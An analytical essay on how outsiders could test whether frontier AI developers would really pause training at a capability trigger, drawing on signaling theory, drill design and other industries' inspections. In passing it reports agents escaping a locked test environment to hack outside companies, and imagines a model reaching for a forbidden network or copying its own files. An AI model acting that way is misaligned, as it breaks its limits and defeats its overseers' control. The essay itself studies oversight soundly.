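# Testing AI Developers' Willingness to Pause Before a Real Trigger Is Reached

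## What is being tested, and why not wait for a real trigger?

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model abilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research institute GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

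A developer promises in its policy that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, known as a capability threshold, the developer will have stricter safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, gave the example of biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, which would call for stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model. Often the developer can add the safeguards and carry on, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it switched on a set of protections called ASL-3. But if the safeguards do not exist or do not yet work, the developer has to stop something. A trigger is a finding or event that, under a developer's own policy, requires it to stop in this way.

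OpenAI reached a real trigger in August 2026. After testing Astra, a model it had not yet released, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Its framework required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

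A developer in this position can pause or withhold a model. Pausing means stopping some or all training or internal use of the model until stated conditions hold. Withholding means keeping a finished model from the public or releasing it only to selected users. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the conditions for halting deployment and for halting development separately. The distinction matters because withholding a model from customers does not prevent accidents that begin inside the developer's own systems. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer that withholds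 a model loses sales but can still use the model for research, while one that pauses training loses time as its rivals continue. A record of delayed releases is therefore weak evidence about what a company would do in the middle of a training run.

### Capacity and willingness

An imaginary developer is ten weeks into a training run that should last sixteen, using tens of thousands of rented chips. One night, a monitoring system reports that the model, while practicing a coding task, tried to reach a network it should not be able to see.

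The company's capacity to pause at that point consists of several practical arrangements. Someone on duty needs the authority to halt the run without first contacting the chief executive. The engineers need a way to save the half-trained model so that they can later continue from the same place, and a list of every other job that uses the model. Contracts with chip suppliers and customers have to allow for delay.

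*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system in which a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Resuming work also takes capacity. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided job by job which could safely resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting.

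By the next morning, the alarm in the imaginary company has turned out to be real, nobody can say how long a fix will take, and a competitor plans to release its own model in five weeks. The chips cost much the same whether they run or not. Willingness to pause is whether the company would choose to stay stopped in these conditions, and the natural measure of it is the largest loss the company would accept before resuming. Suppose one developer would accept a month's delay and another a year's. Both would halt the run that night and still be waiting two weeks later, so an observer who saw only those two weeks could not tell which was more willing to pause.

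Capacity and willingness affect each other. A company that cannot save and resume a run cleanly loses the whole run if it stops, so weak capacity makes every pause more disruptive, and a company that is only moderately willing to pause may do so if it is better prepared. But a developer can also build excellent systems for stopping runs and use them only for faults that delay work by an afternoon. Capacity is much easier to inspect than willingness, and there is some risk that outsiders will measure capacity and report it as willingness.

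### Why the evidence has to come early

The simplest reason not to wait is that a serious trigger may come only once. If the developer then carries on, outsiders learn that it was unwilling to pause from the event they hoped a pause would prevent, when they can do little with the knowledge. They need it for decisions they are making now. Engineers are choosing employers, and legislators are choosing between relying on voluntary frameworks and creating a legal power to block training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed such a power, and Lifland (2026) supports it on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

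Waiting is also a problem because experience so far suggests that not everyone will recognize the trigger when it comes. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that it was high.

The developer also decides whether a trigger has been reached, and it has reasons to prefer finding that one has not. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities, because under the old wording the opposite finding would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Still, a developer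 that is unwilling to pause may never announce a trigger, which would leave an observer waiting for one with nothing to observe. The developer can also change its promise in the meantime, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause.

The time available may be short. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability in February of crossing the next capability thresholds within two years. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models had become better at helping to build their successors. Competitive pressure is already intense. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international means of slowing development, and Axios reported that they acknowledged no company was in a position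 to slow down alone.

### Four kinds of test

Evidence gathered before a real trigger has to come from something milder. In a pause drill, a developer practices halting, on paper or on a live training run, when nothing has gone wrong. A halting plan sets out who stops what, how, for how long, and under what conditions work resumes. Outsiders can examine it beforehand and later compare it with what the company did. A conditional forecast is a probability, recorded in advance, that a developer will pause if a defined trigger occurs. A lower-tier activation is a real but smaller event in which a developer switches on safeguards that its framework requires at a capability level below the one that would call for a pause. Observers treat the event as a rehearsal.

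By December 2026, two developers had held back some training. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, for two weeks in the summer. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. We therefore know that a frontier developer will stop some training in some circumstances, but not whether one would pause for much longer or give up a decisive advantage to do so.

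Automating AI research is probably the most important case. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. A developer at that point would have a tool that speeds up much of its other work, and pausing might mean setting that tool aside while competitors approached the same level.

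Such a pause might be very long. The earlier policy implied that at this level Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. A six-week delay gives little evidence of how a developer would decide on a pause that long.

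Even the people who promoted these frameworks have differed over what to expect from them. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that early policies such as Anthropic's already made a pause more likely if protective measures came too slowly, though he did not regard them as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, wrote in February 2026, before that year's pauses, that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy.

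### Should a developer pause alone?

Judging a refusal to pause requires some view of what a good developer would do while its rivals keep going, and informed people disagree about this.

One view is that a promise to pause should bind a company no matter what its rivals do. In May 2024, the UK government announced that 16 companies had accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, in which they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. That sentence makes no exception for cases where a competitor presses ahead. Critics of Anthropic's change of policy argued along these lines in comments on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another objected that people had relied on the promise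 and made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), treated the episode as a matter of trust.

A company that stops at great cost to itself also gives others a reason to believe its warnings. Williams and Freund thought that a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal of serious risk and could have prompted wider action, although they had already doubted that the company would pause.

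Anthropic's current policy rests on the opposite judgment. It holds that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful developer stops while the others go on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also expects a long period in which a developer cannot make a good case that the risk is low but cannot persuade most people that it is high. He thinks a company that paused then would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. This contradicts the hope that a pause would rouse others, and much of the disagreement depends on which prediction is right. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the chief executives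 of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no one company can slow development without regulation.

An agreement among developers would remove much of the difficulty. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, proposes that when one developer's model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work, the others receive notice and pause related work, and each resumes only when it meets safety thresholds. Antitrust law may prevent such an agreement. Karnofsky is doubtful because he does not regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem.

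Anthropic refuses to promise that it would pause alone, but its policy still commits it to delay development as needed in some circumstances. This commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model at the automated-research threshold, has a clear lead, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A similar commitment applies if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. In other cases, the company "would strongly consider pausing". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

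A test of willingness therefore has to specify what the developer's rivals are doing. If a developer declines to pause in a close race against careless competitors, some observers will see a broken promise and others a defensible judgment, so the refusal alone does not establish bad faith. If it declines when it is far ahead, or when its competitors have also stopped, it can no longer defend itself with the argument against pausing alone, and both groups can hold the refusal against it. These situations are more revealing to put to a developer in advance, but a real trigger is less likely to arrive in them because, as Amodei put it in the essay that Lotz reported, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

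## When does a test tell a willing developer from an unwilling one?

Passing a test gives outsiders reason to trust a developer only if an unwilling developer would probably have failed. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result from a willing developer divided by its probability from an unwilling one. If both kinds pass equally often, the ratio is 1 and a pass gives no information about whether the developer is willing.

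In the calculations below, a company is "willing" if it would accept a six-month pause. The pass rates, prices and probabilities in the examples are invented because nobody has measured real ones.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Before any test, an observer thinks a certain developer is 50% likely to be willing. Statisticians call this estimate the prior. The developer then takes an easy test that 95% of willing developers and 85% of unwilling ones would pass. If 100 of each kind took it, 180 would pass and 95 of those would be willing, so a pass should raise the observer's estimate only to about 53%. Of the 20 that would fail, 5 would be willing, so a failure should lower the estimate to 25%.

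A more demanding test might have pass rates of 60% for willing developers and 10% for unwilling ones. Passing it raises the estimate to about 86%. Failing it lowers the estimate to about 31%, a smaller drop than from failing the easy test, because many willing developers fail it too.

| Invented test | Willing developers that pass | Unwilling developers that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure | Average change in the estimate |
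|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% | 5 points |
| Demanding | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% | 25 points |
| Extreme | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% | 4.5 points |

Easy tests are therefore useful mainly when a developer fails them. An observer should take it seriously if a company cannot say who has the authority to stop a training run at night, but a company's ability to answer shows very little about what it would do when stopping is expensive.

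The extreme test has the highest likelihood ratio for a pass, 10 to 1, but nearly every developer fails it, so it seldom changes an observer's estimate much. If the observer starts at 50%, the average change in the estimate is half the gap between the pass rates of willing and unwilling developers. That gap is therefore a better guide to a test's usefulness than the likelihood ratio alone.

A developer also can't easily make up for easy tests by passing many of them. About 16 easy passes would give as much evidence as one demanding pass if they were independent. They rarely would be, because the same well-drilled staff and tidy paperwork would get an unwilling company through all 16.

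The pass rates are the weakest part of the calculation. Doctors can estimate how often a blood test gives a wrong result from thousands of patients whose true condition later became clear, but only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and very few of those have met a real trigger. An observer therefore has to estimate the rates by thinking about motives, especially what an unwilling developer would gain and lose by passing.

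### When copying pays

Economists have a well-developed theory of this problem, which began with the job market. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them, but they can see how educated they are. Spence makes part of his argument with a numerical example. Each applicant in one group is worth 1 to the employer, and each applicant in the other is worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs a less productive applicant *y* in money, time and effort, and a more productive applicant *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a set level and 1 to everyone else.

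Suppose the level is 1.5. A less productive applicant would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they skip the education. A more productive applicant would spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so they get the education, and the employer can tell the two apart. Any level between 1 and 2 works too. Below 1, the less productive applicants would find it worth copying the others, and above 2 nobody would get the education. Economists call an outcome "separating" if the two groups choose differently and "pooling" if they choose the same.

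Passing a pause test improves a developer's reputation, which makes hiring easier, regulators more patient and customers more trusting. Suppose that is worth $100 million to any developer. If the test costs $20 million, an unwilling developer will take it and pass. Raising the cost to $150 million for everyone doesn't help, because then neither kind of developer will take it. The test separates them only if it costs a willing developer less than $100 million and an unwilling one more, for example $60 million and $150 million.

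Spence also found that a requirement everybody meets can persist for years while conveying no information. Publishing a safety framework may now be close to such a requirement, since so many companies have one. He found too that signaling can fail when every available signal demands too little or too much. If applicants can get only one unit of education or three, one unit demands too little to distinguish anybody and three demand too much. Pause tests may have the same problem, with paper exercises at one end, halts of many months at the other, and little in between that a developer would agree to.

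Written evidence is becoming easier to imitate. *Three Ceilings* (2026), on markets for expert services, argues that a persuasive document stops working as a signal when AI lets anyone produce one for almost nothing. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), a theoretical model, weak and strong senders can produce the same work with AI help. A polished account of how a company would halt development is therefore weaker evidence of effort than it would have been a few years ago.

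### What could make copying cost more

A test may tell a willing developer from an unwilling one if the willing developer has already prepared to pause. A company that expects to pause someday has its own reasons to train staff, allow for delays in its contracts and learn how to restart a halted job, so it loses little more than idle time in a test. An unwilling company has to do all of this just for the test. This advantage is limited, though, because any competent developer will already have made some of the same preparations to protect training runs against ordinary hardware failures.

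Testing without notice makes it somewhat easier to tell a willing developer from an unwilling one. A developer that knows the date can schedule the test between two training runs, brief the people involved and pass with little disruption. Without a date, it has to stay ready all year, and the test may come when a pause would disrupt its work. But much of what a surprise test reveals is poor preparation, which is a lack of capacity rather than willingness. The test shows much about willingness only if it lasts long enough for the company's leaders to want it to end.

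Giving up the power to back out creates the largest difference in cost between willing and unwilling developers. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, contrasted tying hands with sinking costs. A developer that leaves its chips idle for two weeks sinks a cost, because it loses that money whatever it does at a real trigger, while a developer with tied hands bears a cost only if it breaks its word.

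Suppose a developer deposits $2 billion with a trustee and forfeits it if a trigger occurs and the developer carries on. The chance of a trigger during the agreement is 20%. A willing developer expects to lose almost nothing beyond the inconvenience of locking up the money. An unwilling developer that intends to carry on expects to lose $400 million, four times what it would gain in reputation. But an unwilling developer could also sign and then pause to save its deposit if the trigger occurred. The agreement would then have caused a pause, which most observers would welcome, without showing that the developer was willing to pause beforehand.

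Ordinary promises constrain a developer much less. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands, since backing down would damage the company's reputation. But the company can often change the promise first, as Anthropic did when it removed its commitment to pause. *Silent Revision* (2026), a comparison of old and new versions of developers' safety frameworks, lists that removal as an announced change. A company that drops a commitment this way faces only the criticism that follows the announcement.

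It is also hard to know how large the penalty has to be. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had a decisive advantage and then break its promise, so the penalty must exceed everything it could gain by breaking it. They add that sums which seem enormous now might look trivial once AI had greatly enlarged the economy. A developer's position is less extreme, but if passing a test keeps the government from imposing a binding rule, passing may be worth many billions of dollars rather than $100 million. The $2 billion deposit would then no longer deter copying.

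Audiences seem to distinguish somewhat between low-cost and high-cost signals. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, ran experiments on signals between states with four kinds of cost: sunk costs; tied hands; "installment" costs, which the sender will bear in the future whatever happens; and "reducible" costs, which it bears at once but can recover by keeping its word. Reducible costs made signals more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds did so only when they were high. A refundable deposit might therefore persuade people even if it is small, though the experiments measured what people believed and not whether they were right.

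### From a short pause to a long one

A test nearly always burdens a developer less than the decision it stands for. A developer might agree to halt for 14 days in a test, while a real trigger could require 180 days or more. We can estimate how much the short pause reveals about the long one by considering the longest pause the developer would accept.

Imagine an observer who knows only that this limit lies between 1 and 1,000 days. The observer gives equal chances to a limit of 1 to 10 days, 10 to 100 days, and 100 to 1,000 days, and within each range treats every doubling alike. This is a log-uniform distribution, and it suits somebody who is unsure even of the rough size of the answer. The chance that the limit exceeds *d* days is then

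1 − log₁₀(*d*) / 3

which gives about 62% for 14 days and 25% for 180 days.

When the developer completes a 14-day pause, the observer can rule out every limit below 14 days. The relative chances of the remaining limits don't change, so the chance that the developer would accept 180 days becomes 25% divided by 62%, or about 40%. The earlier method gives the same result. Every developer that would accept 180 days passes the test, and so do about 49% of those that would not, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 2.

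A rise from 25% to 40% is real evidence, but the observer would still think the developer would probably not last. A pause of 42 days, the minimum length of Anthropic's delay, would raise the estimate to about 54%. Reaching 80% would take a pause of about 117 days, and a test that long would be a large part of the pause it was meant to predict.

These results depend a good deal on the assumed range of pauses developers would accept. If no developer would accept more than a year, passing the 14-day test raises the chance that a developer would accept 180 days from 12% to only 22%. If some would accept 10,000 days, passing raises that chance from 44% to 61%. The model also assumes that each day of pause is an equal sacrifice, but two weeks between training runs may be a smaller sacrifice than two days near the end of a close race.

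A more serious objection is that a developer may complete the short pause for the sake of its reputation. Spence left this out by assuming that job applicants enter the market too seldom to build one, but frontier developers are few, and the same people watch them year after year. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that slight uncertainty about a player's motives can make it worthwhile to build a reputation early in a repeated game. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes when a player gains by exploiting one. An unwilling developer might therefore pause in several tests that require little sacrifice, then carry on with development when a real trigger is reached.

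An observer learns least from a test that demands little of developers when those developers care most about how they look. In the example, suppose this motive leads 90% of unwilling developers to complete the 14-day pause, instead of 49%. The observer's estimate for a 180-day pause then rises from 25% to just 27%.

### Changing motives and moving rivals

So far we have assumed that the developer has a fixed limit that a test could uncover, but in practice the limit can change. A new chief executive may see the risks differently, a company short of cash may be unable to afford a delay it would once have accepted, and a rival may catch up. Patell and Guest call this "type shift": a signal that would be believable from an actor with stable intentions may not convince if those intentions can change. If there is a 30% chance each year of a change large enough to make an old result irrelevant,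 the estimate of 40% falls back to about 36% after one year and 32% after two.

*International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori, 2016) found that when states' willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes, their past conduct does not affect how later challengers treat them. But a smaller chance of change encourages states to build reputations, because they may need them after their resolve has weakened. By the same logic, a developer that expects to become less willing to pause has an extra reason to pass a test now.

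Rivals' behavior can also determine whether a developer pauses at all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety improves at a steady rate. If the leader's AI development gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both race when the risk is low, while self-interest is enough to make the leader hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

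In the version of the model where companies hold back, a company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader stops at a certain distance beyond the safe level and waits. Two companies with identical motives would give opposite results in a pause test because one was ahead, and an observer could easily mistake the leader's position for good character. The model is much simpler than the real industry, but it gives a good reason to record a developer's position in the race at the time of a test.

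### When the test becomes a target

The more people rely on a test, the more effort developers will put into passing it. The best-known statement of this problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) points out that this wording is a later paraphrase. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when somebody tries to use it for control.

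*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four forms of the law, which Manheim and Garrabrant had set out the year before. All of them could affect pause tests:

- The measure and the quality may differ even when nobody cheats. The developer with the best score may just have had the best engineers.
- The connection may fail at extremes, so that results from short pauses do not carry over to very long ones.
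- Improving the measure may not improve the quality. A company that buys better tools for stopping a run does not become more willing to use them.
- Somebody may set out to game the measure.

Gaming can quickly ruin a good test. If unwilling developers learn to pass the demanding test 50% of the time instead of 10%, a pass raises the observer's estimate that a developer is willing to only 55%, instead of 86%.

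Frankel and Kartik recommend giving the measure less weight than the data seem to justify. In their model, an observer sees a person's natural behavior plus some gaming, which grows with the weight the observer puts on the result. In one illustration, an observer who ignores gaming uses a weight of 1. After people adapt and the observer recalculates, the weight settles at 0.7. The best weight is lower still, perhaps 0.6, because a smaller reward leads to less gaming and more informative results. A regulator following this advice would not let a company's legal permission to train depend on one drill.

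This fits poorly with Spence's theory, in which the reward for passing has to be large enough to cover a willing developer's costs but not so large that unwilling developers take part too. Making the test harder to game does not always help either. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* finds that where better results earn better terms, such as cheaper credit, a partial fix to a measure can increase gaming, because people's trust in the measure grows faster than the difficulty of manipulating it. This does not happen where results only decide who gets a fixed number of places.

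### Criteria for judging a test

The first question is how much more often willing developers would pass the test than unwilling ones. An observer who cannot give a rough answer, with reasons, has no basis for treating a pass as evidence of willingness. The second question is whether the test would cost an unwilling developer more. Both kinds of developer would pay the same for idle chips, but a penalty for breaking a promise falls mainly on those who would break it. Advance notice also matters because it lets a developer choose a convenient week for the test.

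Somebody independent has to be able to check the result, but wide publicity has drawbacks. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof that its AI has a dangerous ability. Publication helps others defend themselves, but a rival may also infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose most from this, so they stay silent more often. A public pause that revealed a dangerous ability would presumably carry the same risk. A company with little lead to protect could then accept publicity more easily than a leading company that was more willing to pause. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel makes rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) adds that showing behavior to more observers can make it less informative to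 those already watching. It may therefore be better to have an inspector who sees everything and publishes little than to issue a press release.

The last criterion is that the test should resemble the real decision. The people who would decide at a real trigger should decide in the test, facing a comparable loss and rivals who behave as they plausibly would. The evidence of danger should be as unclear as it is likely to be in practice. Many exercises would begin by telling the developer that a trigger has been reached, which would skip the stage at which an unwilling company could avoid a pause by never declaring that the trigger had been reached.

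## What can a pause drill show?

A pause drill can test both whether a developer recognizes a trigger and how it responds, provided the people on duty do not know the alarm is a test. Most drills are less ambitious. They range from a meeting-room conversation to stopping a real training run, and passing means something different in each case.

### Three grades of drill

In what emergency planners call a tabletop exercise, executives and senior engineers spend a few hours talking through an imaginary emergency. A facilitator describes it in stages, and at each stage the participants say what they would do. For example, they might first hear that a model near the end of its training has tried to copy its own files, then that a journalist has found out, and then that a rival has announced a release date.

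A pause drill is an inexpensive way to find gaps in a company's capacity to pause. Two people may each believe that the other has the authority to stop the run, or a lawyer may point out that a contract with a cloud provider makes no allowance for delay. The drill is a poor test of willingness, because an executive loses nothing by saying "we would stop". Reluctance is more informative than agreement. If the head of research argues for an hour that the evidence does not amount to a trigger, the company will probably have the same argument when the evidence is real.

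A test of the alert and decision chain begins with a false alarm in the real monitoring system. The engineer on duty has to judge it, wake somebody with the authority to stop the run, get a decision and prepare the command. The drill ends before the command is sent, so the model keeps training. The drill shows how long each step takes and whether the chain still works on a holiday weekend. It also reveals a little about willingness in the middle of the organization, because an engineer who is afraid of stopping an expensive run over nothing will look for reasons to wait, and the delay will appear in the record. It does not test whether the chief executive would accept the loss from a real pause.

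In a live halt, engineers stop a real training run, save the half-trained model, stop every other job that uses it, wait, and start again. The company can't be sure that its list of these jobs is complete, or that the run will restart cleanly, until it has tried. A live halt is also the only drill in which the company gives up training time.

Stopping a training run is not difficult. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or nearly nine a day, mostly because of faulty hardware. Engineers restarted the job each time. A developer that halts a run for an hour as a drill therefore shows almost nothing that these routine interruptions don't already show. To show more, the halt has to last longer than an ordinary fault and result from someone's decision.

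### What developers have promised and practiced

Anthropic has come closest to promising a drill of this kind. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it committed to writing internal procedures for several kinds of incident. The first listed was pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold. The others were a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a severe weakness in a model already in use. Anthropic added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios."

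The exercises would have rehearsed a rule then in force, which required Anthropic to pause training if a model still in pretraining matched or exceeded one that already needed the stricter ASL-3 security. The pause had to last until that security was ready. Anthropic also promised to prepare its staff for such pauses. It had promised the exercises by version 2.1, from March 2025, at the latest, since version 2.2 changed only a footnote.

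The promise no longer appears in the policy. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic lists eight governance commitments, including an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for reporting violations and a yearly outside review, but none concerns incident procedures or exercises. Anthropic does not mention the removal in its changelog, where it describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement for its reasoning. The entries for the four later versions do not mention exercises either, so the promise probably disappeared in the rewrite.

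Anthropic may have had innocent reasons for removing the commitment to run these exercises. The rewrite also removed the commitment to pause alone, which may have made practicing a pause at a threshold seem pointless. Anthropic also writes that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures and to deal with some legal requirements in other documents, so it may have moved its incident planning elsewhere. But the current policy still commits the company to delay development in certain situations, and it would presumably do this better with practice. The removal also weakens outside review, because a reviewer who checks whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments cannot fault it for skipping exercises it no longer promises.

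It is unclear whether Anthropic has ever held a pause drill. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic has disclosed small lapses, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late. The updates, which run to May 2026, do not mention a pause drill. The company may have held drills privately, but outsiders can learn nothing from those.

OpenAI made a similar promise earlier in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). A panel of staff called the Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills, with at least one recommended each year. The company wanted to build "muscle memory" and to practice withstanding "the pressures of our business or our culture", which comes close to testing willingness. However, its leaders had the final say on drills unless the board overruled them, so they could decide not to hold a drill that might test their own resolve.

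The same document contains an imaginary case that could serve as a discussion exercise. OpenAI's staff find a much better way of prompting a model and forecast that the next model will reach "critical" hacking ability within six months. The company must then stop training the next model until it has adequate protections. Something similar happened with Astra in 2026. In the imaginary case, though, the advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees and the board does not intervene. A drill based on this case would omit the disagreement most likely to prevent a pause.

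The internal governance section of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers decision-making, openness within the company and reports of violations, but not drills. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, describes a plan for responding to AI safety incidents. OpenAI writes there that it tests its security with simulated attacks, but does not mention practicing the response plan.

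The most direct evidence across companies comes from two surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute asked developers which of five emergency measures they had in place, including at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the past 12 months. It had asked the same question a year earlier (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

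| Developer | Answer in July 2025 | Answer in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | Four measures, but no live drill | All five measures, including a live drill |
| OpenAI | "Other": described its ability to withdraw or restrict models | "Other": much the same description |
| Anthropic | No published answer | "Other": links to its policies |
| xAI | Tested withdrawal and restriction of models, but no live drill | Did not return the survey |
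| Google DeepMind | No published answer | Returned the survey, but no answer shown to this question |
| Meta | No published answer | Returned the survey, but no answer shown to this question |

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a live drill. The Future of Life Institute gave it a D- overall and noted that it had not published a safety framework. The companies' answers were self-reported, and a one-hour simulation might have been enough to count as a drill. The question also did not mention training, so a developer could truthfully answer yes after practicing how to withdraw a faulty chatbot.

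OpenAI supported its answer by citing its withdrawal of an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. That is better evidence of capacity than a drill would be, since the company replaced a model that people were using. But it gave up very little by reverting an update that users were complaining about. None of the published answers to this question describes a rehearsal of stopping a training run.

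### Evidence from hospitals, airports and nuclear plants

Other industries have tested themselves for decades, with and without warning. Their experience is most useful for showing how differently people behave in a test than on an ordinary day.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, inspects them without notice. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used these inspections to study how hospitals behave under observation. It compared about 245,000 Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with about 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of those admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one death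 in every 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41% to 5.93%.

The effect is small, and the study could not establish what the staff did differently. Still, it suggests that surprise solves only part of the problem. The hospitals did not know when the inspectors would come, but everyone knew once they arrived, and care seems to have improved while they were there. A pause drill that begins with an observer walking into the control room would have the same weakness, because the developer's staff would be on their best behavior from the start.

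Undercover tests at airport checkpoints avoid this problem because the testers look like ordinary passengers. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers working for the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. There is no matching figure for announced tests at the same checkpoints, so we can't tell how much difference the secrecy made. But screeners would very likely have caught more of the items if they had known which passengers to search.

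Some screeners did find out about covert tests in advance. The same inspector general's office reported in 2006 that officials at San Francisco International Airport had compromised tests between August 2003 and May 2004 by tracking the testers on foot and on security cameras, then warning the screeners before the testers arrived. A private company ran the screening there. An AI developer has at least as much to gain from a good result as that company did, and its security staff can read almost everything on its internal systems, including any careless message about an upcoming drill.

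Nuclear power stations rely more on scheduled exercises. Every two years, an American plant rehearses a serious accident with state and local authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency assesses the authorities. The plant has 15 minutes to notify state and local governments after it declares an emergency. The commission also tracks how often staff classify an emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action correctly and on time. The score covers the previous two years of drills, exercises and real events, and a plant that falls below 90% faces closer supervision. If serious faults in a plant's emergency planning go uncorrected for four months, the commission has to consider shutting the reactor down.

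These exercises are a good model for measuring capacity. They have numerical standards, outside graders and consequences, and participants who know the date in advance can still make mistakes under time pressure. But the operators normally work in a control room simulator while the real reactor keeps producing electricity. A plant could score 100% for years without anyone learning whether its owner would shut down a profitable reactor on uncertain evidence.

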